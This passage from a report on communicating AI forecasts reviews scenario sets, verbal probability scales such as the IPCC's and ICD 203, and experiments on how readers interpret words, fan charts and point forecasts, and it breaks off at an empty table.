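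The two sets of scenarios also differ in their lowest level of AI capability. In the OECD's slowest scenario, AI stays at roughly its 2025 level, while the UK office's lowest capability score still means AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026. If readers saw only one set, their idea of how slow progress could be would depend on which one it was.

### How the Safety Report used the OECD scenarios

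The International AI Safety Report summarises all four OECD scenarios in its chapter on capabilities and says there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. It concludes that policymakers need contingency plans for several of them. Scenarios are best suited to this kind of planning, since a ministry can check whether its plan would work in each one without first deciding which will happen.

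Alongside its scenarios, the report makes a conditional forecast that if AI keeps improving at its current rate, by 2030 it will be able to complete well-defined software tasks that take people several days. The "current rate" was a doubling of task length every seven months. METR later estimated a doubling every 3.6 months, so the condition has not held so far. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but planners can no longer use it to know what to expect. Because the forecast states its condition, readers know to watch the doubling time, which they would not have learned from a point forecast of "several days by 2030".

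At least some summaries preserved the range. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins listed all four scenarios for its clients, and the Australian government's summary described paths from a plateau upwards. Four named scenarios, with none presented as the most likely, are hard to reduce to one number because there is no single figure to quote. However, two summaries written for professional readers are weak evidence of how newspapers would report the scenarios.

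### A branching story varies only what it branches on

Scenarios can seem to cover a wide range of futures while holding most assumptions fixed. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, follow the same story of very fast AI progress, then split at a decision about whether to slow down. Comparing the endings shows what that decision might change, but not what might happen if AI had advanced more slowly from the start.

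The economists' forecasts show how much a set of scenarios can miss in this way. The three scenarios varied AI capability, but Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views about the effects of very capable AI than from different expectations of AI progress. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress (61% and 62%), but under rapid progress the economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5% and the AI experts' was 5.3%. To represent this dispute, scenarios would have to hold capability constant and vary how the economy responds.

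Combining several factors in each scenario creates the opposite problem, because readers can't tell which factor causes which outcome. In the UK set, the only scenario in which AI surpasses experts is also the one with the worst security and an arms race. No scenario shows AI taking off and staying under control, so comparing Take-Off with the others can't show whether speed or poor security causes the harm. The Government Office for Science acknowledges a similar gap in its scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. It notes that regulation, culture or limited access could keep use low even if capability is high.

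Karger and colleagues' scenarios each combine different abilities. METR's 27 hours is more than three working days, so AI may already be past the slow scenario's one-day jobs in software, while robots that unload dishwashers in ordinary homes may be further off. Respondents had to choose the description that fitted best overall. Hobbs and colleagues made their own scenarios less rigid by adding eight variants. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues in most respects but AI remains poor at learning and remembering. Each variant makes the set more realistic but also longer, and a reader with twelve scenarios is more likely to pick a favourite.

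### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Both government sets of scenarios leave out probabilities. The OECD team thought the future of AI was too uncertain to assign them, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. The UK office says likelihoods are outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty.

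One reason to agree with them is that it is often unclear what a scenario's probability would measure. The chance that every detail of a long story comes true is close to zero. The UK scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, since the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, and the OECD's don't cover every possibility, so the probabilities in either set wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Karger and colleagues avoided this by asking which of three descriptions would fit 2030 best. Exactly one answer is right, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. But 14% for "rapid" is the chance that the rapid description fits best, not the chance that everything in it happens.

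The other reason is that people tend to treat the most likely scenario as the forecast. The economists gave moderate progress 47%, so they thought it slightly more likely than not that one of the other two scenarios would fit better. The headline "Economists expect moderate progress" would be accurate only in that moderate progress was their first choice. The same problem occurs when a forecast of a date is reduced to its mode, the single most likely year. A planner might also ignore Take-Off after reading that it had a 14% chance, even though it was included to help prepare for severe but less likely outcomes.

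When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may supply their own. If they treat all the scenarios as equally likely, the probability of each outcome depends on how many scenarios describe it. The UK set has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one take-off, so equal weights give 40%, 40% and 20%. Adding a second take-off scenario, with better security, would raise the take-off share to a third without any new evidence. Equal weights on the OECD set give a 50% chance that progress stalls or slows, only because two of its four scenarios describe this.

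Readers may instead keep the scenarios that suit their purpose. The UK Department of Health and Social Care adapted the first step of the office's method by assuming that AI will be highly capable, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the health service's strategic question is how to use advanced AI, rather than whether it will exist. That is defensible for testing how the service would cope with powerful AI. But a hospital system could also be harmed by reorganising around AI that turned out to be less useful than expected, and the three scenarios the department kept can't test for that.

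Climate researchers have disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2001 Stephen Schneider argued that if emissions scenarios were published without probabilities, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic replied that social and technological futures don't offer the repeated observations that such probabilities would need. Schneider's worry proved justified in at least one case. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that many people had come to treat the highest of four standard pathways as the expected outcome, although it had become increasingly implausible.

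Authors who avoid probabilities often still imply that some scenarios are more likely than others. Hobbs and colleagues report that the performance levels their experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, which readers will take as a ranking. The UK office's key findings state that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated", yet in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The finding implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the others in this respect, without indicating by how much.

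It makes sense for AI forecasters to assign probabilities to broad classes of outcomes that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility, and to use detailed scenarios to illustrate each class. "Progress slower than the current trend, 40%" is a forecast that someone can check later if the forecasters say how they will measure progress. A detailed account of a market crash in 2028 illustrates one way progress could slow and doesn't need its own probability. If the scenarios are only meant to test whether a plan would fail, forecasters can leave out probabilities and tell readers not to assume the scenarios are equally likely.

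### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Scenario planners have long claimed that their method makes people less sure of a single future. Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), found some support for this among business students, who gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. The effect depended on how plausible the scenarios seemed, and very extreme ones could leave the ranges unchanged or even narrow them. An AI forecaster who wants readers to take an early or late arrival seriously may therefore do better with a moderately surprising scenario than with a spectacular one. But the students were judging business questions, and a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow.

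Scenarios can also make judgement worse. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts and production decisions* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment in which people used a point forecast to help them predict product demand and decide how much to produce. Some also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, which could lead to worse forecasts and worse production decisions. In a task like this, a sound point forecast deserves a good deal of weight, and a vivid story about high or low demand can pull people away from it. No point forecast of AI timelines has a comparable record of accuracy, so moving away from one does less harm. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that adding a pair of scenarios to a median is harmless.

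One likely problem with scenarios is that their detail makes them persuasive. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the invasion supplied a cause that made the suspension easier to believe, and the average estimate was 0.47% for the two together, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone.

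Philip Tetlock led experts through scenario exercises about the futures of Canada and Japan, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As they imagined more ways events could unfold, they raised the probability of each until the total exceeded 100%. The experts most willing to consider several points of view were the most prone to this error. Someone who gives five AI scenarios 30% each has made the same mistake. Scaling each down to 20% would bring the total to 100%, but it wouldn't make the estimates well judged.

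A publisher can reduce this risk by asking for or stating the probabilities of the broad classes before anyone reads the stories. In the invented forecast, readers would first see the 60% and 40% probabilities of the two conditions, then the table of dates, and then an account of how a slowdown might happen. No experiment has tested this order on AI forecasts.

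## Putting probabilities into words with a defined scale

Many institutions write probabilities as words. "Likely" reads more naturally than "75%" and doesn't suggest that somebody measured the probability. But people attach very different numbers to the same word, usually without noticing. Some organisations try to fix this by publishing a defined verbal scale, which ties each word to a range of probabilities. The best-known scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. US intelligence agencies have another, in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

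| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certainly | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

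The two scales define several of the same words differently. For example, a US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not".

The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, which describes how good the grounds for a finding are rather than how likely the outcome is. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. The invented forecast also gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, but its confidence rating would be low because there is limited evidence and little agreement among experts. Both chances are "about as likely as not", so readers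 need the confidence rating to see the difference.

### Overlapping ranges

On the IPCC scale, an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers may not know whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or continues to 100%. The IPCC means 100%, but the other reading is sensible because someone who thought an event 95% probable would normally call it "very likely".

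The overlap is convenient for a committee. A member who puts the chance at 70% and one who puts it at 95% can both sign a sentence that says "likely", because the word only sets a minimum. With the ICD 203 ranges, they would have to argue about which word to use.

At the low end, the overlap could mislead people who plan for AI. "Unlikely by the end of 2028" is correct on the IPCC scale whether the forecaster sees a 25% or a 1% chance. In the earlier example of effort that does three times as much good if AI arrives early, going from 25% to 1% would cut early arrival's share of the expected benefit from half to about 3%. "Unlikely" starts at 20% on the ICD 203 scale, so a planner using that scale would at least know that early arrival was a serious possibility.

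Overlapping ranges also make a forecaster harder to grade. If everything a forecaster calls "likely" comes true, the record fits the IPCC scale, since "likely" includes 100%. On the ICD 203 scale, the same record would show that the forecaster had been too cautious, if there were enough forecasts.

### The invented forecast in words

Here is the invented forecast on both scales.

| By the end of | Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
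|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | On the border of "very unlikely" | Very unlikely |
| 2028 | 25% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2031 | 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
| 2040 | 75% | Likely | Likely |
| 2060 | 90% | On the border of "very likely" | Very likely |

The middle three rows make a readable sentence: "The milestone is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2028, about as likely as not by the end of 2031, and likely by the end of 2040." Unlike "2031" alone, this shows that the wait could be long and doesn't single out any year as the answer. It resembles Ord's sentence with two dates, but it uses terms with published definitions in place of the undefined "can't rule out".

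The sentence is much less precise than the percentages. If the probability is spread evenly within each row of the original table, the cumulative curve passes 33% at the end of 2029 and 66% in autumn 2037. "About as likely as not" would therefore be correct for any date in a period of nearly eight years, while "roughly even chance" would fit only dates from spring 2031 to autumn 2033.

Two forecasters with very different opinions could also publish the same sentence. One might give probabilities of 5%, 34% and 99% for the three dates, and the other 32%, 65% and 67%. Both would use the same IPCC terms, although the first is almost certain that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2040 and the second sees a 1 in 3 chance that it won't.

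The foundation and the ministry from the start of this report would both struggle to use a defined scale. The foundation's 60% limit for 2031 falls inside the range for "about as likely as not", so the foundation couldn't tell from that phrase whether the forecast is above or below its limit. The ministry couldn't tell from "unlikely by the end of 2028" whether the chance will have reached 25% by then.

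A reporter can still shorten the sentence. The headline "AI milestone likely by 2040" would be accurate, though 2040 is nine years after the median. "AI milestone unlikely by 2028" would be just as accurate but leave a different impression.

### How readers interpret the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC scale on 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Each person read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

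When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, even though half of these people could open the table. When the sentences gave a range beside the word, 41% did. People mostly erred towards 50%. Without numbers, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although "very unlikely" is supposed to mean less than 10%. With numbers, the medians were 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

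The wording of the sentences may have caused some of this. Budescu and colleagues reworded four of them to get enough low-probability terms, so people read, for example, that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who missed the second negative would have answered with a high number. But people also misread "very likely", which appeared only in sentences without a double negative. In a statement about past temperatures, a quarter of them took it to mean less than 70%.

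The same researchers later ran a national US survey (published in 2012) and a much larger study (published in 2014) with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the larger study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the table available separately or with a range printed beside each term. In every sample, people took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The printed range helped most with the extreme terms, raising the share of estimates inside the IPCC's range from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

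Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 scale on 924 people, just over half of them from Australia. The participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats: the probability words alone, with a link to the scale's full table, with a range that appeared on mouseover, or with the range in brackets. The table below gives, for each of the four studies, the share of best estimates that fell inside the intended range.

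| Study | Scale | Words alone | Table available separately | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Illinois | IPCC | 47% (with the next group) | 47% (with the previous group) | 59% |
| 2012, United States | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 2014, 24 countries | IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| 2019, mostly Australia | ICD 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The pop-up did about as well as the link, at 65%. Neither helped much, because people rarely used them. Only 47% of those with the link opened the table, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. In the 2014 study, people clicked through to the IPCC's table only 1 in 8 times. Someone who publishes an AI forecast online should therefore print the numbers in the sentence rather than rely on a glossary or a pop-up.

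The ICD 203 readers did better with no guidance than the 2012 and 2014 readers did with the range in front of them. The studies used different people and different topics, so the scale may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test of whether the boundaries matter, Budescu and his colleagues used Americans' answers to work out where people naturally draw the lines between the terms, then rescored the existing British and Australian answers with those lines. About 40% of the estimates fell in the right range, compared with 26% on the IPCC scale. An organisation creating a new scale can get this improvement by asking readers what the words mean before it sets the ranges.

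We can see how much misreading could distort an AI forecast by replacing the forecaster's probabilities with the average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" from two of these studies. Wintle and colleagues report both sets of averages.

| Statement | Forecaster's probability | Average reading, 2012 survey | Average reading, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" by the end of 2028 | 25% | 44% | 29% |
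| "Likely" by the end of 2040 | 75% | 54% | 73% |

A reader whose interpretations match the 2012 averages would see only a 10% chance of the milestone arriving in the twelve years to which the forecaster gives 50%. This reader would assign much higher probabilities than the forecaster both to the milestone arriving within about two years and to it not arriving by the end of 2040. With the 2019 averages, the reader would be within four percentage points of the forecaster at both dates. But averages hide large differences between individuals, and none of these people were reading about AI.

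### Whether the words are needed at all

A 2021 experiment compared words with plain numerical ranges, using NATO's intelligence scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The researchers analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, who looked at the scale and then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast contained a word, a range, or a word with its range.

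The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50% among people who saw only a word. Half of this group had seen a version of the scale without the numbers, but this made no significant difference to their best estimates. People who saw only a range understood it as well as those who saw both the word and the range, on all three measures.

A minority of people caused much of the confusion. In the words-only group, 11% gave 50% as their answer and as both the lowest and highest possible values, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The researchers suspect that some people simply don't translate probability words into numbers. The forecast's wording may also have contributed. It was about whether "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and for people who saw no range, "half" was the closest thing to a probability in the sentence. When the researchers left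 out everyone who answered 50%, the medians moved into the right ranges, though estimates from words were still closer to 50% than estimates from numbers.

### A word can become a single figure

All of these experiments measure whether readers recover the range the writer intended, not whether they reduce it to one figure. Someone who reads "likely" and thinks "about 70%" counts as a success in the table above, because 70% is inside the range on either scale, even though that reader has replaced the range with a single number.

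Participants also gave a lowest and a highest value, and Wintle and colleagues' main measure compares this range with the official one. It divides the part the two ranges share by their total span. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale has 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The measure seems useful here because it penalises readers for being too narrow. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% scores only 40%, even though that range is entirely inside the official 55–80%. But people gave a range because the researchers asked for one, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have kept a range in mind.

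Readers can also mistake the printed range for the forecaster's uncertainty about the probability. In "likely (66–100%) by the end of 2040", the range defines the word "likely", and the probability in the invented forecast is exactly 75%. Budescu and colleagues suggest narrowing the range whenever the evidence allows, as in "likely (80–90%)". People in their experiment who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

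Readers of AI forecasts tend to remember a year, and no one in these experiments had to say when something would happen. A reader could understand "likely by the end of 2040" as a 75% chance, as the forecaster intended, and still remember only 2040. The results are good evidence for printing numbers beside words, but they don't show that several dated statements make readers rely less on one year.

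### The wording of two international AI reports

The International AI Safety Report does not tie words such as "likely" to numbers in its summary or its section on capabilities by 2030. According to the summary, AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". A climate scientist might take this to mean a chance of at least 66%, and a US intelligence analyst 55–80%. The International AI Safety Report also describes all four of the OECD's scenarios, from stalled progress to acceleration, as "plausible", a word that could fit a 5% chance as easily as a 60% one.

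The probabilities in the Safety Report come from other people's forecasts. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions, by 2030. Five months after the Safety Report came out, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the best FrontierMath score at 88%. The two figures may not cover the same problems, but progress was clearly much faster than the experts' median forecast. Readers can see this because the forecast had a number and a date, whereas no test result could show that "plausible" was wrong.

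The UN panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, has no scale for likelihood or for confidence. The panel mostly uses "may" and "could" for future AI. It also forecasts that, if improvement continues at the current rate, AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". The condition is clear enough, but "soon" could mean 2027 or 2035. A separate outlook lists developments for the short, medium and long term without giving dates. It puts self-improving AI agents under the long term, and only the word "possible" in the heading indicates that they might not be developed.

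The closest thing to a confidence scale in the panel's report is a list of subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include the effect of AI on jobs and whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy. Readers can see that the panel has low confidence on these subjects, but they can't tell how confident it is about anything else.

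Readers can't reduce wording like this to a single number, because it contains no numbers. But two people with very different expectations can both believe that the panel agrees with them.

### Whether AI reports should adopt a scale

A shared scale would be most useful for reports with many writers. Without one, readers can't be sure that "likely" means the same in the Safety Report's chapter on jobs as in its chapter on cyberattacks. Defined terms would also let people check the forecasts later. Broad terms suit weak evidence, because nobody can defend choosing 50% over 55% for an AI milestone in 2031, and "roughly even chance" covers both.

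Disagreement is harder to handle. The two forecasters described earlier gave forecasts ten years apart. One is certain of arrival by the end of 2035, and the other thinks it is impossible. A report that averaged their probabilities would have to call arrival by then "about as likely as not". Budescu and colleagues note that the IPCC chose words partly to bridge differences among its authors, but in AI forecasting those differences are often what readers most need to know. A panel could instead write that its members' estimates run from "very unlikely" to "likely".

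The lack of a track record is another problem. Suppose a panel calls ten developments "likely" and each has a 75% chance. At least nine of the ten will happen about 24% of the time (10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰), and the panel will then look as if it should have written "very likely". It takes dozens of resolved forecasts to distinguish "likely" from "very likely", and statements about 2040 won't resolve for 14 years. Forecasts about the next year or two would build a record sooner, though doing well on those doesn't guarantee doing well on 2040.

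If an AI panel used the IPCC's likelihood terms without a confidence rating, readers who know them from climate reports might assume that the evidence was equally strong. Climate scientists have physical models and long temperature records, and the IPCC usually keeps these terms for findings in which it has high confidence. Few forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive would qualify. Adding "low confidence" to those forecasts would help, although none of these experiments tested whether readers understand that label.

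A defined scale does not make a vague event such as "AGI" any clearer. Budescu and colleagues advise using probability terms mainly for precisely defined events.

An individual forecaster who already has percentages gains little from turning them into words, and the NATO experiment suggests readers wouldn't miss the words. A panel has a better reason to use a scale, because its members must agree on a text and some readers prefer words. It should choose ranges that don't overlap and print numbers beside every term. Writers may object that this looks too precise, but they can get used to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" after its verbal terms from 2004 to 2011. Its staff resisted at first, partly because they thought numbers would look like scientific measurements, but later accepted them.

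The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Before then, the panel's 40 members could each write down the percentage they had in mind for every "may", "could" and "likely" in the preliminary report. If their answers were close, the panel could print the numbers. If they were far apart, the panel would know which sentences hid a disagreement.

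## Testing whether a format weakens the pull of one figure

To measure how far a published figure changes readers' own estimates, researchers have to show different figures to different groups and compare the estimates each group then gives. The experiments on verbal scales did not measure this effect.

### The anchoring index

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). One group sees a high figure, another sees a low one, and both then give estimates.

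Index = (median estimate after the high figure − median estimate after the low figure) ÷ (high figure − low figure)

An index of 0 means the figures made no difference, and an index of 1 means the groups' medians were as far apart as the figures. Values generally fall between the two, according to *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment*. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index was (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

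Suppose some readers see an AI forecast with a median of 2045 and others see one with a median of 2029. Half of each group sees only the median year, and the other half sees a full distribution around it. All the numbers are invented.

| Format | Readers' median after 2045 | Readers' median after 2029 | Difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 2040 | 2031 | 9 years | 9 ÷ 16 = 0.56 |
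| Distribution | 2038 | 2032 | 6 years | 6 ÷ 16 = 0.38 |

The distribution has weakened the pull by a third. Researchers can also measure the pull of each figure separately by adding a group that sees no forecast. If that group's median is 2034, the point forecast of 2045 moved readers 6 of the possible 11 years (0.55), and the point forecast of 2029 moved them 3 of the possible 5 (0.60).

This version requires people to be able to give an estimate without help. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* reports that people struggled to guess how common such diseases were without a hint, so the study used an official figure in place of the median guess from a group given no hint. Many readers of AI forecasts may also have no date in mind, and no official figure could replace their estimates.

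### Why the index should not be zero

A reader who learns something from a forecast should move their estimate towards it. *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty* (Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich, 2026) gives the standard rule for how far. If *x* is the reader's own estimate and *f* is the forecast, the new estimate should be *x* + *w*(*f* − *x*). The weight *w* is σₓ² ÷ (σₓ² + σ_f²), where σₓ is the standard deviation of the reader's uncertainty and σ_f is that of the forecast's error.

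Take a reader who expects a milestone in 2045, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and then sees a forecast of 2031.

| Standard deviation of the forecast's error | Weight on the forecast | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100 ÷ 104 = 0.96 | 2031 or 2032 |
| 10 years | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50 | 2038 |
| 20 years | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 2042 |

If both groups of readers start from the same beliefs and see equally reliable forecasts, the index should equal this weight, so an index of 0.5 could be right. The rule assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, which few AI forecasts have, and nobody knows how large the errors of AI forecasts will be. Even so, it implies that a good format should help readers see how uncertain a forecast is. A reader who thinks "2031" is accurate to within a couple of years will move their own estimate almost all the way to it, and seeing how wide the distribution is should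 make them move less.

Confusion can also make readers revise their estimates less. Beckmann and colleagues model the difficulty of processing a forecast as extra variance that a reader adds to the forecast's own. If the forecast's error and the confusion each have a standard deviation of 10 years, the weight the reader gives the forecast falls from 0.50 to 0.33, even though the forecast is no less reliable. A publisher could therefore lower the index just by making a forecast hard to read.

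### Following people through a forecast and a miss

The second part of the Bank of England study is the most detailed test of a distribution against a point forecast. Each of its 799 participants went through the experiment twice, once with a point forecast and once with a fan chart. McMahon and colleagues describe the sample as 1,600 participants, but that is roughly the number of observations.

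Each run had four stages. In Stage A, people saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts. They then forecast inflation for the current year and the next two, and gave a range for each year. In Stage B, they saw the bank's new forecast, either as a line alone or with a 70% or 90% band. In Stage C, they learned the current year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount in a random direction. In Stage D, the bank updated its forecast in the same format. People could revise their own forecasts at every stage.

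The table shows how many people's forecasts for the last year were within half a percentage point of the bank's.

| Stage | What people had just seen | Share within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Past inflation and past forecasts | 65% |
| B | The bank's forecast | 90% |
| C | The miss | 65% |
| D | The bank's updated forecast | 84% |

The bank's forecast had a strong pull in Stage B in both formats. People who saw fan charts ended up 0.03 percentage points further from the central forecast than people who saw point forecasts, an increase of about 11% over the baseline distance of 0.28 points. The fan charts included the central line, so this is the effect of adding bands to it.

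The fan charts also slightly widened the ranges people gave. McMahon and colleagues compared those ranges with a benchmark of 1.25 points, the width that covered the middle half of past inflation. The baseline range was about 1 point wide. Fan charts added 0.07 points on average, or 5.5% of the benchmark. The 90% fans added about 10% of the benchmark, and the 70% fans had no clear effect.

The ranges stayed far too narrow. People were supposed to choose bounds that would "almost certainly" contain the true value, but most chose a range too narrow to have held even half of past values. With a bell-shaped distribution, a 90% range would be about 3 points wide. The set-up may explain some of this, because people earned more for a narrow range if it contained the outcome. The form was also pre-filled with a range of 1.4 points, which many people seem to have left unchanged at first.

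The two fans described the same uncertainty, so people who fully understood the labels should have given similar ranges after seeing either one. Some probably just copied the edges of the band. That would work reasonably well with a 90% band and badly with a 70% one, which suggests that an AI forecaster who draws only one band should make it wide.

### What the fan charts did after a miss

Across all misses, the format made no clear difference in Stage C. It did make a difference when inflation moved away from the bank's forecast for the last year, which McMahon and colleagues call an "unlucky" miss. After those misses, people who had seen a fan chart stayed 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than people who had seen a point forecast. The difference was 0.12 points after large unlucky misses and 0.25 points after large upward ones.

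The last figure may be too high. When McMahon and colleagues used only each person's first run, before anyone had seen the other format, the benefit after a large upward miss was 0.15 points. For the wider groups of unlucky misses, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. The initial loss was also larger in the first run, at 0.05 points. McMahon and colleagues conclude that the benefit is about five times the loss. The ratio is about eight for the most damaging misses in their main results, and about three in the first run.

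By Stage D, after the bank had updated its forecast, the two formats no longer differed clearly in how close people's own forecasts were to the bank's. People who had seen fan charts still gave slightly wider ranges.

The Stage B result is in the direction an AI forecaster would want, but it is small. If readers of a point forecast gave dates an average of three years from the published median, an effect of the same proportion would increase that distance by four months, which would hardly change how much they relied on the median.

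The Stage C result is about a different aim, the forecaster's credibility. Fan charts might help with Ord's worry that people treat a named year as a deadline, but they would do so by keeping readers closer to the forecaster's figures. Staying close to the figures helped people in the experiment because the simulated bank made the best possible forecasts, which no AI forecaster can promise to do.

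### How often people copy a projection

The average distance between people's forecasts and a published figure can hide how many people simply adopt the figure. Rholes and Petersen counted these people in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* Participants in their laboratory experiment forecast inflation one and two periods ahead, over two sequences of 30 periods. The central bank published either no projection, a point projection, or a point projection with a band of one standard deviation on each side.

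Some participants were in groups of seven, and the group's median forecasts helped determine inflation. Each of the others was the only participant in a separate economy. The table shows how many forecasts were within 0.05 percentage points of the bank's projection, and how large an error participants expected to make.

| Setting | Copied, point only | Copied, point and band | Expected error, point only | Expected error, point and band |
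|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, one period ahead | 41% | 34% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Group, two periods ahead | 31% | 23% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Alone, one period ahead | 38% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Alone, two periods ahead | 26% | 17% | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Adding the band reduced copying in every setting, and reduced it more among people who forecast alone. Those people are the better comparison for readers of AI forecasts, because members of a group also had a reason to follow the bank if they expected the others to follow it. The comparison is still loose, because the solitary participants' forecasts affected inflation in their own economies.

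The band also made people in groups less sure of their own forecasts. For people forecasting alone, the drop in confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. Each combination of format and setting had only about 40 people, although each person made many forecasts.

Less copying did not make people better forecasters. In the groups, the band slightly increased the average error, by about 0.03 points, because the projection people were ignoring was a good one. Weakening the pull of a published figure is an improvement only if readers were giving it too much weight.

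### Bands and sample paths for hospital beds

In *Should I Follow this Model?*, Leffrang and Müller tested two ways of showing uncertainty on 79 students in June 2021. The students saw how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients had occupied in an unnamed country, and forecast the number one, two and three weeks ahead. They then saw a computer model's forecast and could change their own. The model's forecast appeared as a single line, a line with a 95% band, or 20 possible paths drawn at random from the model.

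Leffrang and Müller had expected both displays of uncertainty to make students follow the model more. The band had no detectable effect. With the 20 paths, students typically changed their forecasts less than half as much as with the single line, and ended up about 45% further from the model. The 45% figure is more reliable than the one for changes, because some students changed nothing and the analysis replaced those zeros with a tiny number, which can strongly affect results on a logarithmic scale.

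The result for the band is compatible with the Bank of England study's result. Leffrang and Müller's estimate is consistent with anything from about 22% less distance to about 26% more, so their experiment could easily have missed an effect of 11%.

Following the model would usually have helped. The model's median error was 10.9, compared with 17.7 for the students' first forecasts, although a few large misses made the average errors about equal. Showing the 20 paths therefore reduced the influence of a forecast that was mostly better than the students' own.

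It isn't clear why the paths had this effect. Leffrang and Müller suggest that students became more aware of the uncertainty, partly because the display did not explicitly show a mean. But their example display has the most probable path in red, so the lack of a central line may not be the reason. They also acknowledge that the random paths may simply have confused people. They measured only the students' forecasts, not how sure the students were, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

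### Uncertainty or confusion

Beckmann and colleagues tested the effect of complexity by making a forecast harder to read without changing its content. In June 2020 they asked 1,036 people in the United States to predict inflation over the next 12 months, and to say how many of ten such predictions would be off by more than one percentage point. Each person then saw a forecast from a real professional and how many times that forecaster had been off by more than a point in the past ten years. After seeing this, they could revise both answers.

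The simplest version gave the forecast as one number. Another split it into four quarterly rates, which readers had to combine. A third showed it on a graph with labels 1.75 points apart, so that readers had to judge the value by eye. The last version made readers do both.

| How the forecast appeared | Share of the gap between their own estimate and the forecast that people closed |
|---|---|
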